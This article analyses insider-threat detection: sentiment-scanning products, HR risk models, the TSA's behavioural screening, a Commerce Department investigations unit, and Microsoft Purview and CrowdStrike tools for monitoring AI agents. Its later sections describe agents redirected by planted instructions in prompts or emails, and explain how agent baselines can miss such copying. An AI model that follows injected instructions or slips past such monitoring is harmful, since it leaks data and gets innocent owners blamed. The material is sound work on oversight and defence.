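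Public logs of real activity also have limits. TWOS contains the activity of 24 participants in a competition that rewarded them for both normal and malicious behaviour. The Los Alamos National Laboratory has released real login records with identities removed. Neither dataset shows how an employee with a real grievance and a real job behaves. Synthetic data is still useful for comparing detectors and finding definite mistakes, such as the one about Chris, but false-positive rates measured on it are a poor guide to what an employer would see.

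### What an explanation of an alert rests on

PRODIGAL's researchers wanted explanations for analysts, and language models seem well suited to providing them. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined explanations based on what happens inside the model, rather than on text it writes about its decisions. The main detector is a language model trained further on written summaries of ordinary employees' days from CERT's data. A day's anomaly score is the average surprise of its words or word fragments, called tokens:

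*s* = −(1/*T*) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

*T* is the number of tokens counted. A day that the model predicts badly gets a high score. The explanation is a set of internal features, which are patterns of neuron activity that are stronger on days of misuse.

The first difficulty is that the summaries describe the person as well as the day. They include organisational details and simulated personality scores, so an employee could get a high score partly for having an uncommon job or personality. When Angdembay compared each insider's days of misuse with the same person's other days, the AUC was 0.684 for the full score and 0.851 when only actions counted. The usual evaluation does little to test how well the score separates one person's days, because 99.53% of its comparisons are between different people. Angdembay warns that the improvement is in ranking and not in detection at a working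 alarm threshold, so these figures don't give a false-positive rate.

The features named in an explanation also depended on the comparison group. One analysis used CERT's release 6.2, which has only five insiders. The features originally selected were active on 14 of the 73 days of misuse held back for testing, and all 14 days belonged to two people. Using a different comparison group replaced much of the selection. The original features were closer to a description of a few individuals than to a general sign of insider behaviour.

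Angdembay then removed the selected features inside the model to test whether it used them. The model's predictions of people's actions got slightly worse, so it was using them. But relative to a control edit that removed other features, predictions worsened no more on days of misuse than on matched normal days, and if anything less. The features helped the model predict employees' behaviour in general, but that doesn't show they are signs of misuse.

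Even that kind of test requires comparing the removal with a control edit that is as similar as possible but leaves the features in place, and the result depends on how the researcher measures similarity. There are several reasonable ways to do so. Angdembay made 34 test runs on seven language models, including general models reading web text and security logs. In 33 of them, a carefully chosen change in the measure removed at least 58% of the apparent effect or reversed it. The change was at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures. Random changes of the same size mostly left the effect intact, so an ordinary robustness check would have missed the problem. Angdembay recommends committing to a measure before seeing any results and reporting how much it would have to change to erase the effect.

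These findings do not apply directly to written explanations like the verdicts in OrgForge-IT, which cite particular logins and messages that an analyst can check against the log. In Chris's case, Sonnet cited his normal logins correctly and still returned the wrong verdict, so the analyst also has to check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

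## Reading employees' messages for motive: Proofpoint and Securonix

One of PRODIGAL's detectors counted phrases in instant messages that suggested a plot to steal files. The security companies Proofpoint and Securonix now sell software that searches employees' messages for resentment, stress or loss of interest, which may come before a theft but are much vaguer signs of one. Messages might show why somebody is copying files, which activity logs rarely do. But most people who resent their employer never steal anything, so the value of these products depends on how well a change of mood predicts theft.

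### What the two companies claim

Proofpoint (2026) says its product Communications Insights for Insider Threat Management can monitor email, Teams chats, shared files and use of the Copilot assistant on Microsoft 365, and email, chat, text messages and call recordings on Google Workspace. The software looks for emotional states such as resentment and disgruntlement, and for signs that somebody is coercing the employee. Proofpoint's *From actions to intent* also lists frustration, disengagement and language that suggests a sense of entitlement to data. An engineer's message saying "I built this, so it's mine" would presumably count as entitlement.

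When the software judges a message risky, it sends an alert to the console where analysts follow what employees do on their computers. Proofpoint says in *Insider Threat Management* that it combines such signals with user activity and data movement across browsers, cloud services and email. The analyst sees an AI-written summary and can open the full conversation.

Securonix, in *Insider Intent Agent*, describes a similar product that builds a baseline of each person's tone as well as their activity. It looks for grievances and "perceived injustice", isolation, burnout, anxiety, job hunting, and references to encryption or hiding activity. It also reads what employees type into Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini. It scores each pattern of behaviour, accounting for the sensitivity of the data and how the person compares with their peers, and flags the highest-risk users to an analyst with a plain-language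 summary. According to Help Net Security's *Securonix brings autonomous decision-making to security operations*, the product will also use signals from human resources (HR).

Some of these categories are much better evidence than others. A message asking how to switch off activity logging suggests a plan, and few employees outside the IT department have an innocent reason to ask. Burnout doesn't suggest a plan and many honest people have it, so its likelihood ratio for theft is probably low, even if the software recognises burnout perfectly.

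Securonix claims that its approach "dramatically reduces false positives" and shortens investigations from hours to minutes. It also cites a leading place in a Gartner ranking and a 193% return on investment in a Forrester study, but neither measures how often the software is right about an employee. Proofpoint claims earlier and more precise detection. In a September 2025 announcement, it promised a reduction of up to 90% in "long-tail noise", but that claim concerns a compliance product called Supervision. Neither company's product documents give the recall, precision or false-positive rate of the message analysis, or cite an independent test of it.

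Both companies also present privacy or compliance as a strength. Proofpoint criticises keylogging for collecting too much about users, and says its own product protects them by showing analysts alerts instead of whole conversations. This limits what an analyst can read, but the software still has to process everybody's messages to find the risky ones, and it keeps communications for 90 days. The wider product can also take screenshots.

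### From a change in tone to a case summary

Proofpoint's main example is an employee who steals intellectual property before leaving. Proofpoint lists four warning signs: a change in conversational tone, frustration in messages, increased access to sensitive data and unusual behaviour. The table follows an invented engineer, Anna, through this scenario and separates what the software can observe from what it must infer.

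| Stage | What the software observes | What it infers | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in tone | Anna's messages get shorter and she stops joking in the team chat | She is disengaged | She has a deadline, or bad news at home |
| Frustration | She tells a colleague that the last promotion round was rigged | She has a grievance that could lead to theft | The round was unfair and she is about to complain |
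| Access | She opens 300 design files in a week, four times her usual number | She is choosing what to take | She is writing handover notes |
| Data movement | She copies 40 of the files to a private cloud folder | She is stealing them | She wants to finish the notes at home and ignores the policy |
| Case summary | The four events happened in this order | Her grievance led her to steal | The events have separate causes |

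Even "disengaged" is an inference, because the software assigns messages to an emotional category based on their words, times and recipients. Treating that emotion as a motive is a further step with weaker evidence, since Anna may be angry about the promotion and still have opened the files for her successor.

The signals also overlap, like those that made the late-night export look so suspicious. People often resign because they are unhappy, and people about to leave often open old files to hand them over. Frustrated messages and extra file access are therefore both likely before an innocent resignation.

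The most incriminating event is the copying to a private folder, which a conventional rule would catch without any knowledge of Anna's mood. Message analysis could warn the company earlier. If the change in tone comes a month before the copying, the company can talk to her or reduce her access before she takes anything. But it would have to decide whether to do so with only the weakest evidence.

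Proofpoint says its AI case summary can assemble a full, evidence-based story in minutes and explain "how risk evolved, what signals mattered, and why". Readers can easily mistake a chronological story for one of cause and effect. In the OrgForge-IT experiment, most models connected the phone call with the strange login but still drew the wrong conclusion about Chris. An analyst reading Anna's summary would have to check whether she wrote the quoted words, what she was replying to and whether her manager had asked for a handover. The last check is probably the most useful, and the analyst can't settle it from her tone.

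### How the Insider Threat Matrix represents motive

Proofpoint matches its indicators to the Insider Threat Matrix, a public catalogue of insider behaviour that James Weston and Joshua Beaman launched in 2024. In September 2026 Proofpoint announced that it was sponsoring the project, which an organisation called Forscie governs independently. The matrix contains more than 800 techniques, motivations and capabilities in five categories: motive, means, preparation, infringement (the harmful or forbidden act) and anti-forensics (attempts to hide it).

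Motive is therefore one part of a case file, alongside what an insider could do and what they did. This lets investigators, HR staff and lawyers describe a case in the same words. But an analyst can't tell from a catalogue of possible motives how likely any of them is, or which words in an email are evidence for it. In Proofpoint's *The Insider Threat Matrix™*, Weston and Beaman say that methods and intent are often unclear in the incidents they had in mind.

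In the same interview, they define an insider threat as somebody who intends to cause harm or is likely to, including people whose motivations or circumstances present a credible risk. Anna could fit that definition before she has opened any files. A definition this broad is reasonable for planning defences, but it becomes a problem when software applies it to a named employee.

Combining the categories makes an alert stronger. Proofpoint reports that one customer reduced the number of people analysts had to review by 97%, by matching alerts to the matrix and looking for behaviour across three to five categories instead of reacting to single infringements. This resembles the evidence gate that Kausar and colleagues tested, which cut false alerts but missed some insiders. Proofpoint does not say how many real threats were among the people the customer stopped reviewing, so the 97% figure does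 not show whether the method missed any. The categories also differ in strength as evidence, because nearly every employee has the means to do some harm. If access counts as means, an employee who complains about a manager needs only one more match, such as opening an unusual number of files, to reach three.

### What HR staff think an insider looks like

Studies of past insiders give a basis for looking at grievances. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) reviews some of them, including one by Keeney and colleagues in which 85% of insiders had a grievance before the attack. In the sabotage cases, 92% of the grievances concerned work. Shaw and Fischer found that nine of the ten insiders they studied were in serious employment crises, and that managers had known of the problems weeks or months beforehand, which suggests the managers saw the warning signs but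 didn't connect them with security.

Greitzer and colleagues, at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tried to turn these signs into a model. They asked HR professionals and managers there which worrying behaviours a manager would notice and could record. The result was twelve yes-or-no indicators. The five weighted most heavily were disgruntlement, difficulty accepting feedback, anger management issues, disengagement and disregard for authority. The other seven were poor performance, stress, confrontational behaviour, personal issues, self-centredness, lack of dependability and absenteeism. An indicator counted as present only if the behaviour was severe enough to cause concern.

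The team then needed to know how common each indicator was. When they asked HR experts for probabilities, the answers seemed too high, so they asked how many cases the experts would expect in a year among about 4,000 employees. Those answers looked more realistic. The estimate for severe disgruntlement was 2.5%, or about 100 people a year, and for severe self-centredness 10%.

Twelve yes-or-no indicators can combine in 4,096 ways, too many for anyone to rate, so two HR experts assigned a risk to 110 scenarios. An algorithm used their answers to fill in the probabilities of a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the risk from whichever indicators are present. To check that the model reproduced their judgments, the same two experts rated 61 cases, and the model's scores accounted for 92% of the variation in their ratings (R² = 0.92).

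For the main test, nine other HR professionals and one line manager sorted 24 invented cases from "no concern" to "highest concern". The team compared four models with these ratings. The simplest only counted the indicators present, so it needed no training. The team trained each of the other three on nine people's ratings and used it to predict the tenth person's, repeating this with each person left out in turn.

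| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Counting the indicators present | 0.253 |
| Adding them up with a weight for each | 0.592 |
| Bayesian network | 0.598 |
| Neural network | 0.606 |

The weights clearly mattered, because the raters worried far more about some indicators than others. The more complicated models did almost no better than a weighted sum, although Greitzer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian network because it handles missing information and is easier to explain. But all ten people rated the same 24 cases, so the training data for each of the three trained models included nine other people's ratings of every case in its test. The result therefore shows how well such a model predicts one HR professional's opinion from those of colleagues, but not whether any of the models can identify a future thief.

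Greitzer and colleagues make no judgement about the experts' accuracy. They say the strongest validation would follow employees over time and compare the predictions with actual crimes, which was beyond the scope of their study. The raters disagreed most about some of the states that the commercial products look for. One rater ranked disengagement as the most important of the twelve indicators, and another ranked it as the least important. For a disengaged employee under stress, two raters gave scores of 1 and 2 and two others gave 73 and 74, on a scale that ran into the nineties.

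Later work by Greitzer and colleagues (2013) moved closer to automated message analysis by adding a way to infer personality from the words people use, which they examined on samples of email. In *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats*, Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues surveyed ordinary people to measure psychological variables from the research literature. The security company DTEX (2024) cites Greitzer's early work in a commercial risk model that includes "disgruntled employee" among its indicators. None of this work shows how often disgruntled employees go on to commit crimes.

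### What a grievance is worth as evidence

The 85% figure is the probability that an insider who attacked had a grievance. An employer needs the probability that an employee with a grievance will attack, which depends on how many honest employees have grievances too.

In the earlier example, 10 of the company's 10,000 employees are malicious. Suppose 85% of the malicious employees are disgruntled, along with 2.5% of the others, as the HR experts estimated. A perfect detector of disgruntlement would then list 8 or 9 malicious employees and about 250 innocent ones, a precision of about 3%. That estimate is too favourable, because the 2.5% covers only severe disgruntlement while the 85% covers grievances in general. If a quarter of the innocent employees have some grievance, the detector would list about 2,500 of them, and precision would drop to about 0.3%.

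The 85% figure does not hold for every crime either. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* reports that in banking and finance, people saw only 19% of insider offenders as disgruntled, whereas revenge was the most often reported motive in attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone who steals for money may be content at work, so a detector that looks for resentment would suit a company worried about sabotage much better than a bank worried about fraud.

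These calculations also assume that the software identifies disgruntlement correctly. Greitzer's indicator describes chronic discontent that a manager has observed. A program that reads messages has to distinguish this from jokes, quotations and bad days, and each time it mistakes one of them for disgruntlement, it adds another innocent person to the list.

### Airport officers and the evidence for behavioural signs

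The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried for years to infer intent from behaviour without AI. In the financial year 2007 it began deploying Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by the time the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the evidence.

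GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural indicators to identify people who might threaten aviation. GAO had examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People who tried to detect deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, the same as chance or slightly better. If an officer were that accurate with both liars and honest passengers, a judgement of "deceptive" would have a likelihood ratio of 54/46, or about 1.2, and would raise prior odds of 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 850.

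GAO also found flaws in the Department of Homeland Security's own 2011 validation study. Referral rates varied enough to raise further doubts about how officers used the indicators. The department disagreed with the review, but GAO stood by it and advised limiting the programme's future funding. Its report also cites a 2008 study that the JASON group of scientific advisers carried out for the Defense Department. The group found no scientific evidence for using signs of fear or nervousness to infer "future behavior or intent", as quoted in Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program Only Slightly More Accurate*.

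The TSA revised its list to 36 indicators, which according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog* included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of them, meaning no original research that met accepted standards and applied to the specific indicator. The TSA had submitted 178 sources, of which GAO classed 137 as news or opinion. Only 20 reported original research. Of those, 5 fell short of accepted standards, and GAO judged that another 12 did not apply to the indicators the TSA had cited them for. The remaining 3 supported 8 indicators. In another review the same year, GAO noted that the TSA had no data on the programme's effectiveness.

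The 54% figure doesn't show how often message analysis goes wrong. Airport officers saw strangers briefly and looked for nervous behaviour, whereas workplace software can compare months of an employee's writing with that employee's own baseline, and some messages state a plan outright. Software can also apply the same threshold to everyone, which would deal with uneven referral rates. But if resentment in messages doesn't predict theft, a uniform threshold would spread the errors evenly without reducing them.

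GAO's method of checking evidence applies to these products better than its numbers do. An employer could ask Proofpoint or Securonix for original research on each indicator, so that a study of sabotage and grievances isn't also used to justify alerts about burnout. It could also ask for results from employees who were never under suspicion, which are needed to calculate the false-positive rate.

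### The Commerce Department unit and Sherry Chen

Investigators can accuse innocent people by using an unreliable indicator, or by deciding on a motive first and then searching for evidence of it. In July 2021 the Republican minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on the Investigations and Threat Management Service, a small security unit in the US Department of Commerce. The staff had conducted more than 100 interviews and reviewed thousands of documents supporting allegations from over two dozen whistleblowers.

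The unit began by protecting the Commerce Secretary and gradually took on criminal and counterintelligence investigations that the staff concluded it had no legal authority to conduct. As early as 2014 it searched the department's servers and monitored employees' email accounts for evidence of foreign influence. The searches came to focus on links with the Chinese government, and the unit targeted divisions with comparatively many Asian-American employees. The Daily Beast's *Little-Known Commerce Dept. Unit Spied on Ethnic Employees* adds that the unit noted "ethnic surnames".

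The Senate staff accept that many of the unit's investigations concerned legitimate threats. But they found that it opened frivolous cases, without evidence of wrongdoing, to exaggerate its ability to uncover threats. Employees often had their security clearances suspended or revoked, although later reviews found that most of the allegations lacked merit. Federal prosecutors regularly dismissed the unit's referrals because of flaws in how it had obtained evidence.

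One of the people the unit investigated was Sherry Chen, who worked for the Commerce Department's National Weather Service. According to Axios' *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*, Chen claimed in a lawsuit that agents interrogated her for seven hours, denied her a lawyer, ignored evidence in her favour and forced her to draft an incriminating statement. The unit's referral to the FBI led to her arrest, but the Justice Department later dropped the charges. According to a May 2018 New York Times headline, cited in a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley to the Commerce Department, she had been cleared of spying for China but still did not have her job back. The Commerce Department halted the unit's investigations in May 2021.

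The main failures were a lack of legal authority, weak oversight and the selection of people by ancestry. None of these accounts attributes the failures to an algorithm, so the case doesn't show that Proofpoint's or Securonix's software is inaccurate. The case resembles message analysis in that the unit searched ordinary workplace email for a motive it already had in mind. An employee who is spying is likely to have contact with people in China, but so is one who has relatives there or works with Chinese scientists.

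Software could run such a search on a whole department's email every day, far more than a small unit could read. It might also single out one group without anyone entering a surname, for example if it treats frequent foreign contacts as a risk. But a well-designed system could record every search and the reason for it, so that an inspector could review them. The Commerce unit worked with few written procedures, and the Senate staff say it classified documents to keep outsiders from examining its work.

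### Leads for review, or offers of help

Greitzer and colleagues defend their model as a source of "leads" for security officers, who would otherwise have little to guide them towards the people worth examining. On this view, the scores rank cases and a person interprets each one. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since investigators have to start somewhere and an openly stated list of indicators is better than a hunch based on a Chinese surname. Proofpoint's product also leaves the investigation to an analyst. Proofpoint quotes a customer who says "you don't get to be wrong" when accusing someone of stealing files.

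A score can have consequences before anyone reaches a conclusion, though. In Greitzer's design, monitoring increases with the score, so an employee whom the model wrongly rates as risky immediately loses some privacy. Closer monitoring also turns up more unusual behaviour, because everyone's behaviour looks a little odd in detail. Human review, in turn, depends on the reviewers' judgement. Chen's case passed from the unit's agents to the FBI before the Justice Department dropped it.

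The better defence of reading messages for motive is that employers can respond to early signs with support. Shaw and Fischer thought that timely help with anger, anxiety or other distress could have prevented most of the attacks they studied. Greitzer and colleagues suggest that moving an employee to a more suitable position may benefit both the employee and the employer. Intel's *Threat Agent Motivations* (2015) gives the example of offering a disgruntled employee counselling before the situation becomes harmful. Greitzer (2022) recommends focusing on staff well-being over a punitive "law enforcement" approach.

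This changes how much harm a false positive does. If the company in the example offers its 250 severely disgruntled but innocent employees a conversation, most of them may be glad of it, and a precision of 3% hardly matters. Opening 250 security investigations instead would do a lot of damage. But a helpful employer doesn't need a security console, because Anna's manager could ask her how she is. An AI-written case file that analysts can share with HR and legal staff is a poor way to begin that conversation. Help can also go wrong, and Shaw and Fischer found that managers' ill-considered actions had often made the problem worse.

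### Complaints, disability and language

Securonix describes perceived injustice as an early marker of disengagement or malicious activity. Employees also express it when they report discrimination or unpaid overtime. If staff know that complaints may raise their risk score, some will keep quiet or complain only on their own phones. The company then loses the warning it hoped for and the chance to fix the problem. Greitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who resent surveillance are less committed to their work and sometimes retaliate in secret, so monitoring for resentment could create some of the resentment it finds. They recommend that employers disclose and explain monitoring, apply it evenly, and base it on behaviour that managers already record in performance assessments, whereas continuous analysis of private conversations between colleagues goes far beyond such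 records.

This monitoring puts whistleblowers at particular risk. A person preparing to report fraud may, like a thief, be angry with the company, collect documents, switch to an encrypted app and contact somebody outside. The two differ in what the documents show and who receives them, but an employer guilty of the fraud has an incentive not to look closely. The Senate staff found that the Commerce unit had investigated current and former employees who challenged the lawfulness of its practices. A company could reduce the risk by excluding messages to lawyers, unions, regulators and complaint channels, and by not showing alerts to anyone named in a complaint.

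Isolation, distress and anxiety can also be symptoms of an illness or effects of a disability. Greitzer and colleagues cite the concern that US disability law restricts the use of clinical tests to identify mental disabilities in employees. Sentiment analysis could give a security analyst the same information without a clinical test or a doctor. A personal baseline helps avoid flagging an autistic employee who has always written bluntly, but it may still flag someone who becomes depressed, because their tone changes. SIFMA's *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025), written for financial firms, describes US law as generally permitting insider-threat precautions and EU law as more restrictive, sometimes prohibiting them.

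Language raises a similar problem of unequal errors. Proofpoint says its analysis supports more than 100 languages and dialects, but it may not judge tone equally well in all of them. People writing in a second language may sound abrupt when they mean to be polite, and jokes or swearing may mean different things in different dialects. If the software had a false-positive rate of 1% for one group and 3% for another, innocent people in the second group would be three times as likely to be flagged. An overall accuracy figure could hide this difference, particularly if the second group is small. To check for it, an employer would need false-positive rates for each language its staff use, measured on messages whose meaning fluent speakers have checked.

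## Monitoring employees and AI agents with one system: Microsoft Purview and its rivals

Proofpoint and Securonix look for motives in what employees write. Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management, part of Microsoft's data-security and compliance range, relies more on what people do with files and on events, such as a resignation, that trigger monitoring. Microsoft has been extending it to AI agents since late 2025. The security company CrowdStrike has announced a rival product that is meant to learn the habits of an agent and its owner together. Both companies are applying a method designed for employees to software that has no working hours or career, and sometimes no history.

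### Deciding whom to score

A company sets up Purview by writing policies. Each policy specifies the people it covers, the activities it counts and the triggering event that starts the counting. According to Microsoft, a person covered by a policy normally gets no risk score until a triggering event happens. In the template for data theft by departing staff, the trigger is a resignation or termination date from the HR system, or the deletion of the person's account. In the template for data leaks, it can be a serious alert from data loss prevention software, which applies fixed rules to sensitive files.

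A third template, for "risky users", starts scoring after a poor performance review, a performance improvement notice or a change in job level. It can also start when somebody sends a threatening, harassing or discriminatory message. Microsoft calls these disgruntlement indicators, so Purview also treats a grievance as a sign of risk. However, it can infer a grievance from a demotion without reading any messages.

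A good trigger raises the prior probability that an employee being checked is malicious. Take the earlier company with 10,000 employees, 10 of them malicious, and suppose that 1,000 people leave in a year, including 7 of the 10. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, applied only to leavers, will flag about 6 malicious employees and 10 innocent ones. Precision rises from 8% to about 39%, but the detector misses the other 3 malicious employees because they stayed. The gain may also be smaller, because honest leavers open and copy old files for their successors, which can cause false positives. If the false-positive rate among leavers is 5%, precision is only about 11%.

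The trigger limits scoring more than it limits collection. Once a company turns on an indicator, Purview detects matching activity even from people who have had no triggering event. An investigator who receives a tip can get a report on up to 90 days of someone's activity without adding that person to a policy, according to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*.

### From file counts to a risk score

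After the trigger, Purview counts indicators, such as downloads from the file-sharing service SharePoint, copies to USB drives or private cloud folders, and files shared with outsiders. All indicators are off until the company selects them. In Microsoft's example, 10 SharePoint events in a day have a low impact on the score, 20 a medium impact and 30 a high one. These are fixed rules, but for some indicators the company can instead use the person's own behavioural baseline. Purview can also recommend thresholds based on the previous ten days of company activity, though ten days can easily miss the end of a quarter.

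Daily counts do not catch someone who takes a little at a time, so Purview also adds up what each person has sent out through every channel over 30 days. It compares the total with the norm for the organisation or for the person's peers. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes three kinds of peer: people who use the same SharePoint sites, are near each other in the hierarchy, or have similar job titles. A salesperson may send far more email to outsiders than the average employee but no more than other salespeople. Comparison with peers can also catch an employee who steadily copies 150 files a day when colleagues copy 20.

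Sequence detection comes closest to inferring intent. Purview looks for two or more risky steps in a row, which it sorts into collection, exfiltration (sending data out), obfuscation and clean-up. Suppose an employee downloads a price list, renames it to look like a holiday photo, emails it to a private address and deletes the copy on the laptop. Someone might download, email and delete files for innocent reasons, such as clearing out a laptop before leaving the company, but the renaming is much harder to explain unless the employee wanted to hide something. Purview therefore still includes picture files in such a sequence even when the company has told it not to score pictures.

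The alert's risk score combines the type, number and frequency of the person's activities, their history of risky activity, and a set of "boosters". The score rises if the activity is above the person's usual level, if an earlier case against them was resolved as a policy violation, or if they belong to a group the company has marked as a priority. It can also rise for a "potential high impact user", whom Purview identifies by factors such as seniority, number of subordinates, administrative privileges and contact with sensitive content.

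The last of these measures how much damage a person could do, which is little evidence of whether they are doing any. A finance director can therefore get a higher score than a trainee for copying the same files. It is sensible to use the score to decide which alert to read first, but an analyst who mistakes it for a probability of guilt will be too suspicious of senior staff.

### Pseudonyms and human review

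By default, the analyst sees a pseudonym, such as AnonIS8-988 for Grace Taylor in Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management*. Microsoft says pseudonyms can make reviews more objective, and they would presumably have made it harder for the Commerce Department unit to select people by surname. Real names appear in alerts that the company exports through Microsoft's programming interface or sends to its legal-search software.

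The content of an alert can also reveal a user's identity. On 8 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts would be able to read the AI prompts and responses behind an alert even when the user has a pseudonym. If a user asked an AI assistant to improve a resignation letter, for example, the analyst could probably identify them from the prompt. As a safeguard, Microsoft logs administrators' actions in Purview, including when they view a user's activity.

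Purview combines everything about one person into a single alert, which it can also summarize. An analyst then dismisses or confirms the alert. Confirming it opens a case, and the investigator can then send the employee a reminder of the rules, recommend training or pass the case to lawyers. Analysts can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once, which suggests that Microsoft expects many to be harmless.

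A dashboard shows each policy's "alert effectiveness", the number of confirmed alerts divided by the number confirmed or dismissed over the past year. This differs from precision because an alert counts as confirmed when the analyst opens a case, before anyone has investigated it. If an analyst opens cases on 60 of 100 alerts, dismisses the other 40, and 57 of the 60 people investigated are innocent, effectiveness is 60% and precision is 3%. The measure also leaves out any thieves Purview missed. Microsoft warns in its guide that increasing the volume of alerts may produce more false positives, but gives no rate.

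### What Purview covers for AI agents

Microsoft announced indicators for agents in November 2025. In its product roadmap, it compares agents to human insiders with "machine-speed data processing capabilities" and promises to give agents their own risk score. The main addition is a policy template called Risky Agents, which covers agents built on Microsoft's two agent-building platforms, Copilot Studio and Microsoft Foundry.

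| | Employees | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the scoring | Resignation, poor review, deleted account, threatening message, serious data-loss alert | Risky prompt, response containing sensitive data, access to sensitive files or risky websites, files shared with outsiders, unusually high activity |
| What the software compares activity with | The person's past, the organisation and peers | The agent's own usual activity for the day |
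| Possible evidence of motive | HR events and messages | Prompts the agent received |

For employees, scoring can start with a change in circumstances, such as a resignation or a bad review, before anything suspicious has happened. Agents don't go through these changes, so the agent template starts scoring only when a suspicious event occurs.

The prompts partly make up for this. If somebody planted an instruction, the prompt may be a direct record of what redirected the agent, and investigators seldom have such good evidence for an employee. But the prompt shows only that somebody tried to redirect the agent. The trigger is exposure to a risky prompt, so an agent can meet the condition even if it ignores the malicious instruction.

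Microsoft's documentation is less clear about which agents Purview covers automatically. Its description of the template says it applies by default in every organisation. The training unit *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* says that administrators must add each agent to a policy, as they would a user, and that agents don't inherit coverage from broader policies. It recommends another template, Risky AI usage, which also looks for prompt injection. The automatic policy may cover the two platforms, while administrators have to add other agents by hand. A company should check, because an agent outside every policy produces no risk signal even while sending out data. When Microsoft announced the agent features, it listed other companies' agents in its inventory but did not assign them risk levels.

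Microsoft also postponed the general release, which is for customers with a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 subscription. In a notice updated on 21 May 2026, the company scheduled the release for between mid-June and the end of July (Microsoft, 2026).

### CrowdStrike's shared score for agent and owner

On 4 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) announced Agent Insider Threat Detection, which is meant to learn the normal behaviour of every AI agent and the person who runs it, and to flag departures from that behaviour even when the agent breaks no rule. CrowdStrike's own AI agents then investigate the alert across laptops, logins, cloud services and networks, and return a verdict within seconds, with their reasoning. Flagging the departures is ordinary anomaly detection. The investigation is closer to intent inference because it weighs evidence from several places, but the announcement has no figures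 for how often the verdict is wrong.

Some of what CrowdStrike described was already on sale and some was not.

| Available in November 2026 | Announced for later |
|---|---|
| Investigations by several AI agents working together | Agent Insider Threat Detection (fourth quarter) |
| Human approval before an agent uses a sensitive tool | Human approval for entire agents and workflows (fourth quarter) |
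| Pausing or stopping agents that run on CrowdStrike's own Charlotte AI and AgentWorks | Detection of stolen access keys and compromised coding assistants (fourth quarter) |
| | Checks for CrowdStrike's own agents straying from their intended scope (first quarter of financial year 2028) |

CrowdStrike had therefore promised the baseline but not yet released it. DQ Channels' report on the announcement also lists several of the features as planned for the fourth quarter. CrowdStrike's financial year ends on 31 January, so that quarter probably runs into 2027. The announcement also introduces a "kill switch" that terminates an agent immediately, but does not include it on either list.

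CrowdStrike plans to add an agent's risk to the score it keeps for the agent's owner and computer. This helps when an employee uses an agent to do harm. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of the deleted firewall logs, a shared score would draw attention to the malicious employee.

It would also raise the score of an employee whose agent followed instructions in a planted email while he was asleep. Eight of the ten models in OrgForge-IT made much the same mistake when they attributed to Chris what somebody else did with his account. Microsoft's plan for a separate agent score seems safer, as long as the analyst can still see who owns the agent and what that person asked it to do.

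### Why human baselines fit agents poorly

A baseline provides evidence of intent but doesn't prove it, and the evidence is usually weaker for agents than for employees. The late-night export in the earlier example was suspicious because few honest employees work then. An agent works whenever a person, a schedule or another agent starts it, so for many agents the late hour has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The hour may still help show who started the agent, since its owner keeps working hours. This is the best argument for CrowdStrike's plan to learn the agent's and owner's patterns together.

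Some agents don't exist long enough to establish a pattern of usual activity. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, the security chief of a software company describes AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not be able to tell which agent produced it, particularly if another process created the agent for one job. Purview compares an agent's activity with its usual activity for the day, which doesn't help with an agent that exists for less than a day. A company could build one baseline for all agents of the same type, such as those that check invoices, but it would then be comparing agents with different assignments.

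Longer-lived agents can behave completely differently from one task to the next. Suppose an agent reads 20 files a day to prepare summaries, and once every 30 days reads 2,000 for an audit. Over those 30 days it averages 86 files a day, with a standard deviation of about 355. Denning's test with *d* = 4 raises an alarm only above roughly 1,500 files. If a planted instruction makes the agent copy 1,000 files on an ordinary day, the test raises no alarm, because that is only 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The next audit is 5.4 standard deviations above the mean and sets off a false alarm. Separate baselines for summaries and audits would correct both errors, but only if the software can identify which task the agent has been given.

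When a company replaces the language model behind its agents, they may all start to open more files or call their tools in a different order. A system that compares each agent with its own past behavior would then raise many alarms at once. Comparing the agents with one another avoids these alarms, since they have all changed together, but it would also hide any fault that the new model has introduced in all of them. The security team could start a new baseline with each update, but it would then have little history to compare with just when it most needs to check what has changed.

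Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural baselines, surveyed security professionals, and Help Net Security reported the results in November 2026. Nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. Few answers fell in between, perhaps because some respondents were thinking of simple agents that repeat one job and others of agents that plan their own steps. About 72% also said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, but non-human identities include accounts that run the same backup every night, which are very easy to baseline.

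When Abnormal AI asked where organisations would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% chose AI agents. The company has an interest in that answer. Help Net Security does not give the number of respondents or the full wording of the questions, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. They also reflect how effective people think their baselines are, since nobody tested them.

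### Attributing an agent's action to a person

Agents often log in with a person's credentials. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that pays a supplier twice, which security software treats as an authorised user performing an authorised task. Sharing a login also distorts the baseline for the person's normal activity. If an employee copies 50 files a day and her agent copies 500 under the same login, the software sets her baseline at 550. She could then take 300 files herself on a day when the agent is idle and still be below it.

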